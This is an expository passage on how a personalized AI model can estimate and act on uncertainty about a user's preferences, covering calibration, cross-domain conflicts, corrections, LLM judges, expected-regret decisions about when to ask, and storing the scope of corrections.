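### Uncertainty about the user's weights

A system that fits weights to Denise's choices can also estimate how uncertain those weights are. Lee and colleagues represent each user as a bell curve, and they describe two users with wide curves. One had an uncertainty of 0.75 after only 3 comparisons, all favoring the same style. The other had an uncertainty of 0.56 after 10 comparisons, which favored five different styles. Almost any new comparison would help with the first user, but with the second, the assistant needs to find out whether the preferred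 style depends on the situation.

Uncertainty is useful only if the system's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. On a dataset of text summaries with 100 training comparisons per user, the average gap between predicted and actual rates was 13.5 percentage points for a shared model and 7.6 for Lee and colleagues' method. With 150 comparisons per user, their method had a slightly larger gap than the shared model, 12.2 points versus 11.6. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) found that a personalized reward model's uncertainty correlated with its errors at 0.45 to 0.51 on several tasks. That is enough to rank predictions roughly by risk, but many confident predictions will still be wrong.

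The main weakness for transfer is that each user's curve has the same width for every request. Under the shares of variation assumed earlier, the assistant starts with a standard deviation of 0.64 for a person's settled preferences in either flights or insurance. After 200 flights, its uncertainty about Denise's flight preference has fallen to 0.05, but its uncertainty about her insurance preference should still be 0.59. If it reports its confidence about flights when she asks about insurance, it understates its uncertainty by a factor of about 11.

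### Conflict between domains

The assistant can also make a separate forecast from each part of the record and check whether the forecasts agree. Suppose it forecasts from Denise's fares that she will score 53 on the 100-point scale of how much protection people buy, but forecasts 67 from her hotel nights before presentations. The two forecasts average 60, the same as the population average, so a single combined forecast would hide the conflict.

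Such conflicts are common even when nothing has gone wrong. Under the same assumptions, averages of 20 choices from two different kinds of situations would correlate at 0.36. For about 38 percent of users, one average would fall above the population's and the other below it. A conflict is therefore weak evidence that something has gone wrong, but it is still a reason for the assistant to look for a feature that separates the two records. Here, that feature could be the size of the possible loss.

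Agreement can mislead as well. A tight budget would make Denise look thrifty in every domain, and forecasts based on very little data will agree because they all stay close to the population default.

### Comparison with the population default

A more direct test is to predict the user's choices in a hidden domain and compare the result with the population default:

benefit of personalization = error of the default − error of the personalized forecast

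If the result is negative, the assistant would have done better to ignore the user's record. In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) calculate this difference separately for each group, because an average benefit can hide harm to some groups. They cite a study of sleep apnea in which adding age and sex to a model improved its overall accuracy but increased errors for older women and younger men.

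Some personalized systems fail this test even on familiar tasks. On a dataset of simulated users with very diverse preferences, Lee and colleagues found that a single shared model was right 90.4 percent of the time, while four earlier personalized methods scored 86.6 to 89.0 percent. One of them, the reward factorization method by Shenfeld and colleagues, scored 94.4 percent for users in its training data but 81.1 percent for new users, so a developer who tested it only on known users would have missed the problem.

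Testing transfer for one person takes a lot of data. Suppose people split evenly on each choice, so the default is right half the time, while the personalized forecast is right 62 percent of the time. The assistant would need about 130 hidden choices to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive. Cornelis and colleagues show that in some real datasets, no test could reliably establish whether personalization helps or harms a group.

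Even 130 restaurant choices would test transfer to only one new domain, so if Denise's flight choices predict them well, that counts as a single success. Data from many users would show whether restaurant and flight preferences usually go together, but not whether either predicts Denise's insurance choices.

### A run of corrections

Corrections show that something is wrong after the assistant has acted. Suppose the initial chance that a preference doesn't fit a new domain is 10 percent, and Denise corrects 10 percent of the answers if it fits and 50 percent if it doesn't. Each correction multiplies the odds that the preference doesn't fit by 0.50 / 0.10, or 5, and each answer she accepts multiplies them by 0.50 / 0.90, or 0.56. The chance that it doesn't fit rises to 36 percent after one correction, 74 percent after two consecutive corrections, and 93 percent after three.

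A user's correction can reveal a mistake that the agent had no earlier sign of. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user named Kate tells an AI agent that her favorite drink is Coke. The next day she is sleepy, and the agent brings her Coke again. She says she prefers tea when she is sleepy. The agent had a clear answer in its records, so it had no reason to ask first.

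Liang and colleagues prove that if preferences change at some unknown time, an agent that never learns from corrections will keep making mistakes at a constant rate. An agent that corrects its record after the first mistake makes at most about one mistake per change. The proof assumes that the correction tells the agent what it should have done, but real users may say only "not that", or say nothing because it is easier to fix the problem themselves.

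A personalized AI also gets the fewest corrections on the decisions where they matter most. Denise might correct five restaurant bookings in a month, but she chooses an insurance plan once a year and may not find out it was the wrong one until a hospital sends a bill.

### Automated judges as monitors

A developer could have a second language model read the assistant's answers and flag those that misuse personal information. PersEvalBench, the source of the Las Vegas birthday example, tests how well such judges work. It contains 403 scenarios, each with a good answer and one that makes a single mistake in using the user's history. Judges see one answer at a time and decide whether it is right, uses too little personal information, or relies on personal information too heavily or where it shouldn't apply.

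Liu and colleagues also had two people judge 100 of the scenarios. These were the percentages of mistakes that each judge labeled correctly, and of good answers that it wrongly flagged:

| Judge | Too little personal information | Too much or inapplicable information | Good answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9 | 70.0 | 26.0 |
| GLM-5 | 58.3 | 60.0 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3 | 52.5 | 11.0 |
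| Qwen3-32B | 25.0 | 32.5 | 1.0 |
| People (average) | 94.4 | 56.3 | 5.5 |

People were much better than the automated judges at noticing when an answer left out personal information it should have used. Over the full test, the judges mislabeled 26.6 percent of these answers as using too much. A developer who relied on that label would make the assistant use even less personal information. Highlighting the relevant parts of the history barely helped, so the judges' main difficulty was deciding what role the information should play.

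For over-personalization, the best judge caught more mistakes than people did, but it also flagged about a quarter of the good answers. False alarms matter because most answers are likely to be good. If 10 of every 100 answers contained a mistake, a monitor with Kimi K2.5's rates on the full test would correctly label about 7 of those 10 and flag about 22 of the 90 good ones. A monitor with Qwen3-32B's rates would correctly label 3 and flag 2 good ones.

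Judges did much better when they saw both answers together, picking the good one 89.0 percent of the time. So a developer might have the assistant write one answer using its memories of the user and one without them, then let a judge choose. But this works only if the judge gives personalization about as much weight as users do.

### What users prefer

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this with 87 people, who compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair used their memories. From about 100 pairs per person, the researchers selected 15 in which the memories had made a substantial difference.

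When the model was simply told to use relevant memories, people preferred the answer with memories 38.7 percent of the time and the answer without them 41.9 percent of the time, and the rest were ties. When it was encouraged to personalize as much as possible, the figures were 34.6 and 49.3 percent. So even true memories from a person's own life don't reliably improve an answer.

The researchers then tested automated judges on the 291 pairs where people had a clear preference. People chose the answer with memories in 45.0 percent of these pairs, but GPT-5.2 chose it in 67.2 percent. GPT-5.2 agreed with people about 58 percent of the time, barely more than the 55.0 percent it would have reached by always choosing the answer without memories.

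A simple model trained on people's choices did better. It used 12 features of each pair of answers, including how relevant the memories were and whether an answer assumed more about the user than the question established. It correctly predicted 72.8 percent of choices by people outside its training data. Its two largest weights were for extra headings and greater length, so it had partly learned what people like in any answer. Its accuracy was 67.0 percent without the memory features, which suggests that judging memory use added about 6 points.

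The model was also more accurate when it was more confident. It was right 83.7 percent of the time on the half of the pairs where it was most confident, and 88.8 percent of the time on the most confident quarter. That quarter is only about 73 pairs, so the exact figure is uncertain. An assistant could use such a model to rely on a memory only when the model was confident that the user would like the result. It would still need a fallback for the remaining cases.

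Ten of the participants repeated some comparisons three days later. Where they had expressed a strong preference the first time, they chose the same side again 73.9 percent of the time. The paper describes its model as approaching this level, but a model could be more accurate than that. If every choice has the same chance of matching a person's settled preference, 73.9 percent agreement implies that about 85 percent of choices match it, so a perfect model of settled preferences could predict about 85 percent of choices.

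### Apply, ignore or ask

Even a well-calibrated probability doesn't tell the assistant what to do, because some mistakes cost more than others. Let *p* be the probability that a preference applies, *b* the benefit of using it if it does, and *h* the harm of using it if it doesn't. Expected regret is how much worse an action is, on average, than what the assistant would have done with full information:

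expected regret of applying the preference = (1 − *p*) × *h*

expected regret of ignoring it = *p* × *b*

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that Denise's willingness to take risks extends to health insurance. If it does, the high-deductible plan is worth $1,000 more to her than the plan most people want. If it doesn't, choosing that plan leaves her $3,000 worse off. In thousands of dollars, *b* is 1 and *h* is 3:

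| Action | Regret if the preference applies | Regret if it doesn't | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the preference | 0 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Ignore the preference | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The assistant should ignore the preference even though it probably applies, because applying it is better only if *p* is above *h* / (*b* + *h*), which is 0.75 with these stakes.

A question that settled the matter would remove the regret, so it is worth asking if it costs less than both 1.2 and 0.6. The assistant should guess only if Denise values the time and trouble of answering at $600 or more. For a dinner with *b* at $2 and *h* at $6, the same probability would make a question worth only $1.20. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) concludes more generally that uncertainty matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

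If a question costs $200, asking is best when *p* is between 0.20 and 0.93. Below 0.20, the preference is too unlikely to apply for the question to be worth its cost. Above 0.93, the expected loss from acting without asking is less than $200.

The calculation so far assumes that Denise's answer is right. *CAPTURE* (2026) allows for wrong answers, which seems realistic for someone who has never had to choose a plan. If she is right 90 percent of the time and the assistant follows her answer, the remaining expected regret is 0.6 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 3, or 0.18, so the question is worth $420 instead of $600.

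An error in *p* can do more damage. If the assistant thinks the probability is 0.90 when it is really 0.60, it will calculate an expected regret of 0.3 for applying the preference and 0.9 for ignoring it. It will choose the high-deductible plan without asking a question that costs $400, and the true expected regret will be 1.2. The assistant therefore shouldn't take *p* from its confidence about flights. It could better start with how often similar preferences have carried over between similar tasks for other users, then adjust for the warning signs in Denise's case.

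### Choosing a useful question

A question can reduce uncertainty without being worth asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a question has no information value if the answer wouldn't change the assistant's beliefs, its permissions or the value of any action. Asking Denise whether she enjoys gambling might teach the assistant something about her, but the answer won't help with this decision if the assistant would recommend the same plan either way.

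*Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that act without a request, proposes that the assistant's question depend on the source of its uncertainty. If the assistant is relying mainly on what most people want, it should ask about the user's general preference. If it knows the general preference but not the situation, it should ask about the situation. For the condolence letter, it could ask how well Denise knows her colleague. The paper also notes that users may have no fixed preference, in which case more questions won't uncover one.

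*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that does this kind of calculation for each request. A language model lists several things the user might want and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's possible answers to a question, finds the best action after each answer, and calculates how much better the result would be, on average, than if it acted immediately. It asks the question only if the improvement exceeds the penalty for asking.

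In a simulated kitchen, the system prepared meals for users with hidden preferences, such as nondairy milk or drinks served first. It satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. These results relied on examples of other users' preferences. Without those examples, the system satisfied 50 to 52 percent, about the same as a system that always asked, while asking about one-eleventh as many questions. The users were simulated, so they always answered and never became annoyed. The system considers only one question at a time, so it can miss pairs of questions that are useful only together.

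More reasoning didn't improve judgment about when to ask for clarification. On a test with ambiguous questions, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very little clarification at higher reasoning effort, apparently because it used the extra effort to write its answer.

### Responding to uncertain preferences

Asking is not the only reasonable response to uncertainty. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, showed people 500 conversations in five languages and had them choose between replies. In some conversations, the user's preference was clear. In others it had become uncertain, or the user had shown that it had changed. These were the percentages of choices for each kind of reply:

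| Reply | Clear preference | Uncertain preference | Changed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the old preference | 90.4 | 8.5 | 6.2 |
| Ask for missing information | 2.4 | 27.0 | 20.0 |
| Check whether the preference still holds | 2.0 | 28.4 | 24.6 |
| Offer several options | 4.0 | 26.6 | 23.0 |
| Adjust to the new evidence | 1.2 | 9.5 | 26.2 |

People wanted the assistant to act on a clear preference without checking. When a preference was uncertain, they were almost equally happy with a question, a check or a choice of options. Denise's assistant could show her the high-deductible plan next to the generous one and say what each would cost in a bad year, without first asking how she feels about risk.

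Language models recognize suitable replies much more often than they write them. When the preference was uncertain, eight models picked a suitable reply from four options 82.4 percent of the time (guessing would be right half the time). Only 36.9 percent of the replies they wrote themselves were suitable, compared with 83.1 percent when the preference was clear. Most of the failures came from acting on the old preference. When told which kind of reply to use, the models could write a suitable one in 95 percent of cases, so their difficulty was in choosing the kind of reply. Models show a similar bias toward applying preferences when they write answers in the BenchPreS tasks.

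Better prompts, including step-by-step reasoning and an accurate history of the user's preferences, did not consistently fix this. Training the models on people's choices helped more, closing about a third of the remaining gap in how acceptable the replies were for unfamiliar users and conversation styles. Language models and simulated users supplied most of these ratings, so the improvement may be smaller with real users.

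### Reversible actions and defaults

If Denise can easily undo a mistake, *h* is smaller and the assistant can take more chances. If the harm in the insurance example were 0.5 instead of 3, the expected regret of applying the preference would fall from 1.2 to 0.2, below the 0.6 for ignoring it. The assistant should then apply the preference, and it should ask first only if the burden of asking is less than 0.2.

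Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this by letting simulated users correct an answer after receiving it. With one small language model, REVOIR then needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more. An assistant that always asks before acting would waste the user's time on tasks like choosing the length of a draft, where she can see the problem and fix it in seconds.

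An action is easy to reverse only if the user notices the mistake in time. Denise will see at once that a letter is too blunt, but she could easily overlook an exclusion in an insurance policy. The assistant can make the insurance choice easier to reverse by filling in the enrollment form, marking the assumption it made about risk, and leaving her to submit the form before the deadline.

Ignoring a preference usually means using the population default, so the benefit *b* is larger for users the default suits badly. The default also shouldn't be to do nothing if that would leave Denise without insurance.

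Some parts of an answer should not depend on preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) proposes that assistants freely personalize style, tone and format, but keep factual accuracy and safety-critical information the same for everyone. It would allow personalization on sensitive topics only with safeguards such as transparency and user control. An assistant can give Denise a short explanation of her insurance options, but it still has to include the deductible.

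### The burden of questions

A question takes time to answer and interrupts the user, and a person who gets too many may start to answer carelessly or stop using the assistant. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies several tasks that compete for one person's attention. An agent can look for the missing information itself before asking, or continue with other work while it waits for an answer.

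Suppose Denise is willing to answer three questions a week and the assistant is unsure about 20 decisions. It can calculate how much regret each question would prevent and ask the three that would prevent the most. One of them would almost certainly be about her insurance. A test that counts only correct decisions would reward the assistant for asking about all 20.

An answer can also improve later decisions, a benefit that the calculation for a single choice leaves out. *EgoVeil* (2026) tested a system that predicts what people would want to keep private in video from wearable cameras. The system asked about only 5 percent of decisions. With the same number of questions, its later predictions improved more when it used its own method to choose what to ask about than when it used another method. The answers came from existing annotations, so the test doesn't show how people would react to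 being interrupted. Still, it suggests that an assistant should save its questions for cases where it is likely to be wrong.

### Storing the scope of a correction

When Denise rejects the high-deductible plan, the assistant has to decide how broadly to apply the correction. She may want more cover this year because she has an operation coming up. She may always want generous health insurance, or she may avoid any choice that could cost her thousands of dollars. If the assistant applies the correction too broadly, it might start buying her expensive refundable tickets, but if it applies it too narrowly, it could make the same mistake with her home insurance.

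*MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, labels corrections as temporary, specific to a scenario or long-term, and keeps temporary ones out of its lasting records. This reduces the risk that one unusual request will change everything the assistant does, but the system has to infer the right label from the conversation. The warning signs are of little help here because a single correction fits all three explanations of Denise's choice.

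The assistant can tell them apart by asking a short question after the correction: "Is this just for this year, for health insurance generally, or whenever you could lose this much?" Denise has just thought about the decision, so her answer is likely to be better than one she would have given months earlier. Asking then also spares her a separate interruption. The assistant can then store her answer with the choice that prompted it, so she can see why the record changed and correct it later.
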